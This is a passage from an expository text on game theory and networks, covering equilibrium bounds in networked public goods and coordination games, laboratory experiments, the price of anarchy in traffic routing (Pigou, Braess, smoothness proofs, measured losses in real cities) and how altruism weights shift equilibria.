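With continuous effort and a concave benefit, the optimum is easy to compute because total payoff is concave in everyone's effort. Finding the best equilibrium is hard, so researchers look for bounds that depend only on simple features of the network.

One such feature is the independence number m, the size of the largest group of players with no links among them. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, prove that when δ = 1, the largest total effort in any equilibrium is exactly m x*. They also identify the best equilibrium in two extreme cases:

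- If effort beyond x* is worth almost as much as it costs, the best equilibrium approaches the one whose contributors have the most links in total.
- If effort beyond x* is worth almost nothing, it approaches the one with the lowest total cost.

Chadha and Kulkarni extend the result on total effort to δ below 1. If δ is above a threshold that depends on the network (0.618 for both the star and the square), the largest total effort is at least m x* and at most

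x* (m + 1 + 1/(m − 1)).

The equilibrium that reaches the maximum may have m separate groups of contributors instead of m separate contributors. The members of each group are all linked to one another and share the work equally.

For lines and other trees, simpler bounds hold whenever δ is at least ½. In a line of n players, the largest total effort is between n/2 and (n + 1)/2 times x*. In a line of seven, it is 4x*, with players 1, 3, 5 and 7 contributing.

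A bound on effort does not by itself bound payoff, as the star showed. To derive a payoff bound from an effort bound, Chadha and Kulkarni use a number σ between 0 and 1, which compares the average value of effort beyond x* with its cost. For four players with a benefit of 2√z and δ = 1, σ is 2/3.

Let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest number of links that any player has. If everyone lived alone, total payoff would be n(b(x*) − c x*). The best equilibrium adds at least

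c ((1 + δ d_min) σ − 1) m x*

to this, provided that σ is at least 1/(1 + δ d_min). It adds at most c δ d_max times the largest total effort.

The paper's upper bound has an extra factor of σ, which makes it too low. When only the centre of the star contributes, the paper's formula puts total payoff at no more than 6, but the actual total is 7. The paper's argument uses the fact that each unit beyond x* is worth at most c, which gives the bound without σ.

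In our examples the bounds work out as follows:

| | Lower bound | Best equilibrium | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Square** | 6 | 7.66 | 8 |
| **Star** | 5 | 7 | 13 |

The bounds are fairly tight for the square, where everyone has two links, but loose for the star, because the upper bound is calculated as if every contributor had as many links as the centre. The square's optimum is 12, so we could tell that its price of stability is between 1.5 and 2 without finding any equilibrium. For the star, we could tell only that it is between 1.23 and 3.2.

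### Coordination games on a network

In the public goods game, even the best equilibrium yields less than half of the maximum total payoff in some networks. In coordination games, by contrast, the best equilibrium reaches the maximum, and the only danger is that players end up in a worse one.

*Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) studies games in which people in a network play a two-player game with all their neighbours at once. Each person must choose the same action against every neighbour, and their payoff is the sum of what they get from each link. In the paper's coordination games, two neighbours who both choose option i get v_i each, and neighbours who choose differently get nothing from that link. The paper considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

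If everyone chooses the option with the highest value, v_max, every link yields its maximum payoff and nobody wants to switch. The price of stability is therefore 1 in every network.

The price of anarchy can be higher in a network than between two players. For two players, the worst equilibrium is for both to choose the option with the lowest value, v_min, so the ratio is v_max/v_min. In a network, some neighbours may also fail to match. Davis and colleagues prove that the highest possible ratio over all networks is

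v_max × Σ_i 1/v_i.

For the programs worth 2 and 1, this is 2 × (½ + 1) = 3, compared with 2 for a single pair. For a network that reaches 3, take two teams of three people, where everyone works with all three members of the other team and nobody on their own team. In each team, one person uses A and two use B. A person who uses B matches two others and gets 2 × 1 = 2. Switching to A would match only one person and give 1 × 2 = 2, so there is no gain. A person who uses A would also get 2 with either program. Everyone gets 2, but if they all used A, everyone would get 6.

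This equilibrium corresponds to the one where two colleagues each choose A with probability 1/3, but nobody in the network randomises. Instead, a third of each team always uses A.

To prove that no network does worse, suppose a player has d neighbours, of whom d_i choose option i. In equilibrium, the player's payoff u is at least v_i d_i for every option i, since otherwise they would switch to it. So d_i is at most u/v_i, and adding this up over all options shows that d is at most u × Σ_i 1/v_i. The most the player could get is v_max × d, so whatever the size or shape of the network, that maximum is at most v_max × Σ_i 1/v_i times what they actually get.

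With k options, the worst network raises the price of anarchy by at least k − 1 and multiplies it by at most k. It is multiplied by k when all options are equally good. Two players then get the highest possible payoff whenever they match. But if four players in a square choose between two equally good options, two adjacent players may choose one option while the other two choose the other. Each player then matches only one of two neighbours, so half of the possible payoff is lost, but nobody gains by switching alone.

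Both ratios require an equilibrium, and putting a game on a network can create or destroy equilibria. Two people playing rock–paper–scissors have no equilibrium without randomising. Davis and colleagues point out that three people in a triangle do have one if a win is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Each person chooses a different action, so each beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Conversely, some games have an equilibrium for two players but none in a triangle. A two-player equilibrium always carries over if we can split the network into two groups with links only between them, because one group can take the first player's action and the other group the second player's.

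### Which equilibria people reach in experiments

Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested the public goods game at Utrecht University with 300 people, mostly students, in groups of four on the six networks in the table above. In each round, everyone chose an investment between 0 and 1, then saw what all four had invested and earned. A group usually played 20 rounds on a network, and everyone kept the same position throughout. The benefit was logarithmic, with x* = 1. In the star, the average payoff per round was 41 points in the centre's equilibrium and 35 in the leaves' equilibrium.

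Groups seldom reached an exact equilibrium, though they did so much more often than by chance. This was easier in the star and when all four players were linked to each other than in the networks in between. Individual players fitted their investment to their neighbours' choices six to seven times as often as whole groups reached an equilibrium. When play settled, it was almost always on one of the stable equilibria that the theory predicts. In the star, this is the equilibrium with the lower total payoff.

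On average, people earned 12% less than in the best equilibrium of their network. They fell much further short of the social optimum. When all four players are linked, every equilibrium gives an average of 41 points, but each player would get 80 if everyone invested the maximum of 1. Some groups cooperated more than in equilibrium, mainly in this network and when they played 40 rounds instead of 20.

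Subjects earned the most when all four were linked, and the least in the star and the line. In theory, the square has a better equilibrium than the fully linked network. But players in the square have to agree on which two will contribute, whereas in the fully linked network any contributions that add up to 1 form an equilibrium. A network with a better equilibrium may therefore produce lower payoffs in practice than one where players can easily find an equilibrium.

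People's concern for fairness could also affect which equilibrium they reach. When only the centre of the star contributes, it earns less than the leaves. If it dislikes this, it contributes slightly less, the leaves make up the difference, and the centre withdraws further. *Social preferences on networks* (Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024) proves that if everyone in the star mildly dislikes inequality, the only equilibria that survive are close to the one in which only the leaves contribute. A dislike of inequality can therefore lead to a more unequal outcome. With our payoffs, the gap between the centre and the leaves rises from 1 to 2.46, and the total payoff falls.

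The argument works only if there is a player whose neighbours have no other source of the good, like the centre of the star. It doesn't apply to the square, where each player's neighbours have another neighbour whom the player can't rely on. The players' attitudes also have to fit their positions. For instance, an altruistic centre might keep contributing even if the leaves earn more.

To test this, Rezaei and colleagues first measured how much each subject cared about others' payoffs. They then let groups adjust their investments continuously while watching one another. Most investments were close to the equilibria for selfish players. Groups whose members' attitudes suited their network positions reached the predicted equilibria more often and settled sooner, but the researchers found no evidence that concern for others made payoffs more equal or raised their total.

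Other experiments have mixed results on how people choose between equilibria. Rezaei and colleagues report that when Charness and colleagues (2014) let people choose between only two actions, risk dominance best predicted their choices. An action is risk-dominant if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Suppose A pays 4 if a neighbour also chooses A and 0 otherwise, while B always pays 3. The best equilibrium is for both to choose A, but B is risk-dominant because A pays only 2 on average when the neighbour is equally likely to choose A or B.

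Rosenkranz and Weitzel report that earlier studies of coordination games on networks had conflicting results. Cassar (2007) found that groups tended towards the equilibrium with the highest payoffs in all three kinds of network she tried. Berninghaus and colleagues found that people on a grid were more likely to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium than people on a circle with the same number of neighbours. Boun My and colleagues found no significant effect of the network. Experiments by Choi and Lee (2014) and Charness and colleagues (2023), cited by Rezaei and colleagues, suggest that letting players talk to each other is a more dependable way to help them coordinate than the choice of network.

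The shape of the network may matter much less when there is nothing to coordinate. In the standard linear public goods game, a player gets back less than one unit for each unit they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing whatever the others do. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2010) describes ten-round games of this kind with people recruited online. Contributions varied a lot from one game to the next, but which of the five networks people played on had no noticeable effect.

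People can also do better than any equilibrium. Gallo and Yan (2021) ran an experiment on fixed networks using the linear-quadratic game from the previous section, where the only equilibrium has too little effort. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024) reports that smaller groups sustained significantly more effort than in equilibrium and earned more as a result.

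## Bounding the loss without solving the game: traffic and congestion

We had to find the equilibria, or at least know the network, to measure the loss in the games so far. This may be impossible for a large city, because the planner doesn't know exactly who travels where or how travel time on each road depends on traffic. In some games we can still prove that no equilibrium is worse than the optimum by more than a certain factor, without finding either of them. Computer scientists developed many of these bounds for traffic.

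In a routing game, the nodes are junctions, the links are roads, and the players are drivers, who each choose a route from an origin to a destination. The delay on a road rises with the number of drivers who use it. Two drivers affect each other only if their routes share a road, so who affects whom depends on the routes they choose. Each driver wants to minimise their own travel time and the planner wants to minimise the total, so the price of anarchy is now the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

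The simplest version has a continuum of drivers, so many that one driver's choice has a negligible effect on delays. In equilibrium, no driver has a quicker route. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard first example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. In the version in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002), everyone travels between the same two places by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it.

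Suppose drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. The narrow road is quicker unless everyone is on it, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour. The average time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the equilibrium average to the lowest possible average, is therefore 4/3.

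At the optimum, half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, so nobody is worse off than at equilibrium. But anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

One more driver on a road with delay c(x) adds c(x) + x c′(x) to total travel time. The first term is that driver's own delay, and the second is the extra delay for the x drivers already there, which the new driver ignores. If c(x) = ax + b, the sum is 2ax + b. The planner therefore doubles the congestion term ax, just as they doubled the network term in the linear-quadratic game.

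### Braess's paradox

A new road can make every trip longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this in 1968, and *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a simple example. Everyone drives from S to T through either V or W. The roads from S to V and from W to T each take x hours, where x is the share of drivers on that road. The roads from V to T and from S to W always take an hour each. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and every trip takes 1.5 hours.

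Now suppose the city builds a road from V to W that takes no time. The first driver to try the route S–V–W–T needs only ½ + ½ = 1 hour, so others follow. In the new equilibrium everyone takes this route and needs 2 hours. Going back to an old route doesn't help, because it also takes 2 hours.

The planner would leave the new road empty and keep the average at 1.5 hours, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

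Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) looked for such roads on maps of three cities in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They simulated drivers travelling between one pair of points in each city and closed one road at a time. Most closures slowed traffic, but closing any one of 6 roads in Boston, 7 in London or 12 in New York sped it up. The list of harmful roads could be different for other origins and destinations.

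### The 4/3 bound and steeper delays

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the minimum possible is at most 4/3 in every network with a continuum of drivers, if the delay on each road is ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and a and b are at least zero. The bound holds for any number of roads, origins and destinations.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give a short proof. Let x_e be the traffic on road e at equilibrium and y_e the traffic at the optimum. Imagine freezing all delays at their equilibrium levels. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving drivers to the optimal routes can't lower the total:

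Σ_e c_e(x_e) x_e ≤ Σ_e c_e(x_e) y_e.

The left side is the equilibrium cost. The right side differs from the optimal cost by a_e(x_e − y_e) y_e on each road. For a given x_e, this difference is largest at y_e = ½x_e, where it equals ¼a_e x_e², which is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost. Therefore

C(equilibrium) ≤ C(optimum) + ¼ C(equilibrium),

and rearranging gives the factor of 4/3.

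The bound is higher if delays rise more steeply. Engineers often assume that the delay on a road rises with the fourth power of traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example takes x⁴ hours, everyone still uses it at equilibrium, and the trip takes an hour. The planner would keep 67% of the drivers there, and their trip would take only 12 minutes. The average time across both roads would be 28 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 2.15.

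Roughgarden proved that this is the worst case for any network whose delays are polynomials of degree at most 4 with non-negative coefficients. For degree p, the worst ratio is

1 / (1 − p (p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)).

| Highest power of traffic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case ratio** | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 2.15 | 3.51 |

Two parallel roads are enough to reach each of these ratios, so a more complicated network can't make the worst case worse. In the linear-quadratic game, by contrast, the worst case depended on the network's largest eigenvalue.

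The ratio grows without limit as p increases, so no finite bound covers all possible delays. But Roughgarden and Tardos found that, as long as delays never fall when traffic rises, total travel time at equilibrium is at most the lowest total a planner could achieve with twice as many drivers. For linear delays, Correa and colleagues show that this holds with only 25% more drivers. In Pigou's example with 1.25 units of traffic, the planner would put 0.5 on the narrow road and 0.75 on the wide one. Total time would be 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the same as the total at equilibrium with 1 unit.

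### The smoothness method

If there are only a few players, such as haulage firms that each send one large convoy, one player's choice can noticeably change the delays. There may then be several equilibria with different total delays, and finding even one can be computationally intractable. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) describes a method that bounds the total delay of every equilibrium at once.

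Let s be any list of the players' choices and s* an optimal list. Write (s*_i, s_−i) for the outcome when player i alone switches to their part of the optimum and everyone else stays with s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all s and s*,

Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side adds up the costs of n separate switches, one for each player. The inequality limits how much the other players' current choices can raise these costs.

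If s is an equilibrium, then

C(s) = Σ_i C_i(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The equality holds because social cost is the sum of the players' costs. The next step holds because no player can gain by switching alone, and the last step is smoothness. If μ is below 1, we can move μC(s) to the left and divide by 1 − μ:

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

The proof of the 4/3 bound follows the same steps with λ = 1 and μ = ¼.

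### The 5/2 bound for individual drivers

To use the method, we need to find suitable values of λ and μ. Suppose the delay on road e is a_e k + b_e when k drivers use it. Let x_e be the number of drivers on the road in s and y_e the number in s*. A driver who switches alone finds at most x_e + 1 drivers on each road of the new route, counting themselves. Since y_e drivers use road e in s*,

Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ Σ_e [a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e] y_e.

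The terms with a_e contain the product y(x + 1), and for whole numbers x, y ≥ 0,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

To check this, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which gives 5y² + x² − 3xy − 3y ≥ 0:

- If y = 0, the left side is x².
- If y = 1, it is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers.
- If y is 2 or more, its lowest value over all x is y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

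The terms with b_e are no problem, since b_e y_e is at most (5/3)b_e y_e. Adding up over all roads gives

Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s).

So λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and every equilibrium costs at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2 times the optimum.

A game with four drivers and three towns, U, V and W, reaches this bound. The roads from V to U and from W to U take no time. Each of the other four roads takes as many hours as it has drivers.

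| Trip | Direct route | Hours if all go direct | Detour | Hours if all take detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U to V** | U–V | 1 | U–W–V | 3 |
| **U to W** | U–W | 1 | U–V–W | 3 |
| **V to W** | V–W | 1 | V–U–W | 2 |
| **W to V** | W–V | 1 | W–U–V | 2 |
| **Total** | | 4 | | 10 |

If everyone takes a detour, nobody can gain by switching alone. For example, the driver going from U to V would be the third on the direct road and would still need 3 hours. But everyone taking the direct route is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 here. With a continuum of drivers and linear delays, a worse equilibrium like this can't occur, because all equilibria have the same total travel time.

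### Why the bound also covers unsettled play

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once for each player, to show that they wouldn't gain by switching to s*_i. This action doesn't depend on what the others do, and the smoothness inequality holds for every s. The proof therefore still works if s is random and we average each line.

Suppose a navigation app draws a list of routes at random and tells each driver which one to take. Each driver must decide whether to follow the advice before hearing it. If no driver expects to gain by choosing a fixed route instead, the distribution of routes is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Randomised Nash equilibria and the correlated equilibria from earlier are special cases. In every coarse correlated equilibrium, the expected total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

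Roughgarden's example has four drivers and six parallel roads, each with a delay equal to the number of drivers on it. If all four choose different roads, each has a delay of 1. If they all choose at random, each shares a road with an average of 0.5 other drivers and has an expected delay of 1.5. This is also an equilibrium, but its expected delay is 1.5 times the optimal delay.

The bound also applies to drivers who never settle on a route. Suppose they play the game every day, and in the long run no driver's average travel time is higher than if they had always taken the best single route in hindsight. Several simple learning rules guarantee this. If delays are linear, the average total travel time is then at most 2.5 times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks to zero over time. The bound worsens gradually if drivers only come close to their best responses. For example, it rises from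 2.5 to 2.89 if no driver's travel time is more than 10% above what it would be after switching routes.

Because a smoothness bound must hold for all these kinds of play, it can overstate the loss in ordinary equilibria. When individual drivers choose among parallel roads between the same two places and delays are linear, the total delay in any equilibrium without randomising is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Some randomised equilibria exceed that ratio, so no smoothness proof can give a bound of 4/3.

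In some games where players build the network themselves, the method gives no finite bound. If one player switches strategy while the others don't, the network may become disconnected, which has infinite cost in these models. Researchers have used other proofs to find finite bounds for the equilibria of such games.

### Where the proof relies on adding up costs

We used the sum in the first line of the proof to turn n separate equilibrium conditions into one statement about social cost. Roughgarden notes that it is enough for social cost to be at most the sum of the players' costs. We used the sum again to derive 5/2 when we grouped the drivers' delays by road. That step requires an hour of delay to count the same no matter which driver has it.

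Suppose the planner judges an outcome by its worst-off player, who here is the driver with the longest trip. One driver's time is at most the sum of everyone's, so the first line still holds. But the smoothness inequality must now bound a sum of n costs by a multiple of a single driver's cost, so λ may have to grow with the number of drivers. Roughgarden's 2002 paper reports that the worst ratio for the longest trip grows with the size of the network.

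How we compare people's costs matters in practice too. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies several assumptions about how these costs compare to a model of Zurich with 188 junctions and 14,178 trips. The measured price of anarchy depended on the assumption even without tolls, and so did the toll at which the inefficiency was greatest.

For games with payoffs, the inequality is reversed. Let V be the objective, such as total payoff. If Σ_i u_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≥ λV(s*) − μV(s) for all s and s*, every equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the maximum of V. Some games in which firms choose where to open branches satisfy this with λ = μ = 1, which guarantees half of the maximum. In those games, V may also include benefits that the firms don't receive, because the proof needs V to be at least the sum of the firms' payoffs.

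### A game with no finite bound

Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026), in *Cities at Play*, study people who choose where to live. A neighbourhood with few residents can't support shops and schools, and one with too many is overcrowded, so each person's payoff first rises and then falls as the population grows. In their example, a continuum of people with total size 1 choose between a red and a blue neighbourhood. The payoffs lie on straight lines between these points, where δ is a small positive number:

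| | Empty | Half the population | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | δ | 1 | 0 |
| **Blue** | 3δ | 1 + 2δ | 2δ |

The planner would put half the people in each neighbourhood, for a total payoff of ½ + ½(1 + 2δ) = 1 + δ. But then people in red would be slightly better off in blue. As they move, both neighbourhoods get worse, but blue always stays a little better. In the only equilibrium, everyone lives in blue and gets 2δ. The price of anarchy is therefore

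(1 + δ)/(2δ).

With δ = 0.01 it is 50.5, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Smoothness can't help, because someone who moves alone from a crowded blue to an empty red gets only δ, and living in red is worthwhile only if many others move too.

This example also has a version of Braess's paradox. Before a small improvement to blue, blue had the same payoffs as red, people split evenly, and the total payoff was 1. The improvement raised every payoff in blue by 2δ, but the equilibrium total fell to 2δ. The city can undo the damage by improving red by the same amount.

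Gairing and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the cost of such repairs, assuming that payoffs are concave in population and that an investment costs the area between a neighbourhood's old and new payoff curves. To guarantee that every equilibrium reaches a share ε of the original optimum, a city needs to spend at most 0.81ε² times that optimum. Guaranteeing 10% therefore costs at most 0.81% of the optimum.

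### Measured losses on real roads

A worst-case bound doesn't tell us how much time drivers actually lose. Researchers have estimated this with models of real road networks and, less often, with recorded trips:

| | Place | Method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Youn and colleagues** | Boston, New York, London | Simulated traffic between one pair of points | Up to 1.30, 1.28 and 1.24 |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Eastern Massachusetts | Demand and delays inferred from traffic data | About 1.5 on average |
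| **Monnot and colleagues** | Singapore | Recorded trips compared with ideal trips | At most 1.34 |

Youn and colleagues modeled Boston with 246 road segments and assumed that delays rise with the tenth power of traffic. The theoretical worst-case ratio under that assumption is 3.51, but the highest they found was 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles per hour. Even 1.30 probably overstates the usual loss, since it is the peak over all traffic volumes.

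Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, give the loss in hours instead of as a ratio. In their simulation of Barcelona, drivers spend 670 more vehicle-hours in total at equilibrium than at the optimum.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used actual traffic data but had to infer where people were going and how delays depend on traffic. Their estimated price of anarchy, about 1.5, is above the 4/3 limit for linear delays, which is possible because road delays aren't linear. Errors in the inferred demand or delays would also affect the estimate.

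In Singapore, students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) compared the students' trips to school with the best times from Google's route planner, and estimated a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. In a later version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), they compared the trips with travel times on empty roads instead. No routing could make trips faster than this, so the resulting ratio of 1.34 is an upper bound on the price of anarchy. For public transport, they also excluded waiting at stations from the ideal time, and the ratio rose from about 1 to 1.18.

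The combined figure hides a large difference between kinds of transport. For students who went by car, the ratio was 1.86, so losses on the roads could be large. The students also seem to have been only roughly at equilibrium. Of those who used the same kind of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route. But students who weren't the fastest in their group of similar travellers took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes.

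Correa and colleagues explain that losses are usually far below the worst case because, even in rush hour, much of a trip's duration would be needed on an empty road. With delays that rise with the fourth power of traffic, the bound falls from 2.15 to 1.30 if no road takes more than 1.75 times as long as when empty. Los Angeles, the most congested US city in a 2005 report, had an average slowdown of 1.75. At 1.48, the average for very large American urban areas, the bound would be 1.21. In the realistic examples they cite, total travel time at equilibrium was at most 1.15 times the minimum.

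The amount of traffic matters as well. In Pigou's example, suppose the narrow road takes x hours when x units of traffic use it, and vary the total:

| Total traffic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratio** | 1 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.03 |

In light traffic, the planner would also send everyone down the narrow road. In heavy traffic, most drivers have to take the wide road either way. The planner starts using the wide road at a demand of 0.5, but selfish drivers start only when demand passes 1, which is where the ratio peaks. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) prove in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that this factor of two holds for linear delays in any network. If the planner changes which routes to use at some level of demand, selfish drivers make the corresponding change at exactly twice that level.

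Wang and colleagues report that in real networks, too, the ratio rises and falls as traffic grows, with several sharp peaks, and returns to 1 in heavy congestion. But *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs a simple network of parallel roads where the ratio stays above a fixed level greater than 1 at every traffic volume.

A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that traffic flows well. Monnot and colleagues point out that in a severe jam, a planner who can only change routes may be unable to help, so the price of anarchy is low even though everyone is stuck. The model takes the number of trips as given, so it leaves out the harm people do by deciding to drive at all.

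Even where better routes would save time overall, some drivers would have to accept longer trips. Hoffmann and colleagues give an example in which three drivers need 5 minutes each at equilibrium. At the optimum, two need 3 minutes and one needs 6, which lowers the average to 4. If they take turns on the slow route, each averages 4 minutes over three days. In their Barcelona simulation, such turns took a median of 11 days to even out, but more than 90 days in 5% of cases. On any given day, a driver assigned the slow route could still save time by ignoring the plan.

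## Varying the weight players put on others, from selfish to the planner's objective

A driver on the slow route could save time by ignoring the plan, but might keep to it out of concern for the others. In the example with three drivers, suppose that leaving the 6-minute route would return everyone's travel time to 5 minutes. The driver who left would save 1 minute, and the other two would lose 2 minutes each. A selfish driver would switch, though a planner would want that driver to stay. The driver would stay if they valued a minute of someone else's time at least a quarter as much as a minute of their own.

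To study such cases, we can give each player the objective

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × total payoff,

where α is the altruism weight. At α = 0 the player is selfish, and at α = 1 they have the planner's objective. Since a player's own payoff is part of the total, it always counts in full, and everyone else's payoff counts α times as much. The objective is therefore the same as

u_i + α Σ_{j≠i} u_j.

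This is the player's perceived payoff, and u_i, the payoff from the game itself, is their material payoff. The driver above stays on the slow route if α is at least ¼.

### From Edgeworth to the laboratory

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick divided the pursuit of happiness into an egoistic and a universal kind. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth objected that this leaves out everything in between. A person might follow one of many "impure methods", in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction" of what their own does. Edgeworth then set the idea aside and built his economics on self-interest.

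Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik, in *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games*, credit the economist John Ledyard with the modern version, which adds up payoffs with fixed weights. Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993) surveyed experiments on whether people are selfish or cooperative. In a simple experiment, four students receive $5 each and privately decide how much to put into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each student, including the giver.

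A selfish student gives nothing. A student with altruism weight α loses 50 cents on each dollar given and values the others' gain of $1.50 at 1.5α, so they give everything if α is above 1/3. In practice, groups usually contribute between $8 and $12 of the possible $20. Different values of α could explain why some students give everything and some give nothing. But others give part of their money, which a student in this model is willing to do only if α is exactly 1/3, so the altruism scale describes real people only roughly.

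### Converting between scales

Researchers write the objective in several ways. In each, α is the weight on another player's payoff divided by the total weight on one's own. In the table, n is the number of players.

| Objective | α | Value equal to α = ½ when n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff + a × others' payoffs** | a | a = ½ |
| **Own payoff + κ × total payoff** | κ/(1 + κ) | κ = 1 |
| **(1 − β) × own payoff + β × average payoff** | β/(n − (n − 1)β) | β = ¾ |
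| **(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × others' payoffs** | δ/(1 − δ) | δ = 1/3 |

Apt and Schäfer (2011) prove in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that such conversions leave the equilibria unchanged, because the objectives differ only by a positive factor. But the same number can mean different things on different scales. In a group of 100, β = ½ corresponds to an α of only 0.01, although it sounds like a balance between oneself and the group. Players approach the planner's objective only as κ grows without limit, but they reach it at δ = ½. Above that value of δ, they care more about others than about themselves.

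A negative α describes spite. *Social Interactions and Social Preferences in Social Networks* (Hsieh and Lin, 2019) lets α range from −1 to 1. At −1, a player would give up almost a euro to make someone else lose one.

### Altruism in the linear-quadratic game

In the linear-quadratic game, extra effort by player i raises neighbour j's payoff at the rate φ g_ji x_j. An altruist adds α times this effect to their own marginal payoff, so their best response is

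x_i = b_i + φ Σ_j g_ij x_j + αφ Σ_j g_ji x_j.

If links are symmetric, the two sums are equal, and the equilibrium is

x = (I − (1 + α)φG)^(-1) b.

Altruists therefore choose the same efforts as selfish players whose links are 1 + α times as strong. At α = 1, this factor is 2, which gives the planner's solution. In the three-player star with φ = 0.25, the results are:

| α | Actions (centre, each leaf) | Material payoffs (centre, each leaf) | Total payoff | Share of the gap closed |
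|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 1, 1 | 1, 0.75 | 2.5 | |
| **0** | 1.714, 1.429 | 1.469, 1.020 | 3.510 | 0% |
| **¼** | 2.019, 1.631 | 1.627, 1.124 | 3.876 | 25% |
| **½** | 2.435, 1.913 | 1.800, 1.248 | 4.295 | 53% |
| **¾** | 3.038, 2.329 | 1.961, 1.386 | 4.733 | 82% |
| **1** | 4, 3 | 2, 1.5 | 5 | 100% |

At α = −1, everyone chooses their standalone level of 1. A link benefits both neighbours equally, so a player who dislikes the neighbour's gain as much as they like their own has no reason to respond to the link.

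At α = ½, the centre's effort has risen less than a third of the way from 1.714 to 4, but more than half of the gap in total payoff has closed. This is because the first increases in effort add the most to total payoff, and the last ones before the optimum add almost nothing.

Stronger links make partial altruism less effective. The loss in total payoff is proportional to the squared distance between the players' efforts and the planner's, if standalone returns are proportional to the leading eigenvector of the network. In that case, the share of the gap that remains is

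(1 − α)² × ((1 − ρ)/(1 − (1 + α)ρ))²,

where ρ is the spectral radius of φG. With α = ½, the share that altruism closes is:

| ρ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the gap closed** | 72% | 67% | 60% | 44% | 28% | 7% |

When ρ is close to ½, the planner's efforts are very large, but players with α = ½ choose only about four times their standalone effort, which is far below the optimum.

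Altruism also strengthens feedback, and an equilibrium exists only if (1 + α)ρ is below 1. With φ = 0.4, the star has an equilibrium when players are selfish but none once α reaches 0.77. Total payoff has no maximum at this link strength.

In the star, more altruism raises everyone's payoff, but in congestion games it can make the worst equilibria worse, as Rahn and Schäfer (2013) note in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*.

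### How much altruism makes the optimum an equilibrium

We can also ask how altruistic players must be to stay at the social optimum. Apt and Schäfer use the κ scale, on which each player maximises their own payoff plus κ times the total payoff. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest κ that makes some social optimum an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

In the two friends' project, both working gives each friend 2 and a total of 4. A friend who switches to goofing off gets 3, but the total falls to 3. Working is therefore at least as good if

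2 + 4κ ≥ 3 + 3κ,

which requires κ ≥ 1. The selfishness level is 1, or α = ½ on our scale.

For any social optimum, Apt and Schäfer consider each switch that would benefit the player who makes it, and divide that player's gain by the fall in total payoff. The largest such ratio is the smallest κ that keeps everyone at that optimum. Equivalently, for each such switch, α must be at least the player's gain divided by the others' combined loss. The friend who goofs off gains 1 and the other loses 2, so α must be at least ½.

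In a larger prisoner's dilemma, suppose each cooperating player pays c to give every other player b. The required α is then c/(b(n − 1)), which falls as the group grows because each act of cooperation benefits more people. In the experiment with the envelope, a contribution has a fixed total value that the group divides. If the experimenter multiplies contributions by m, the required α is

(n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

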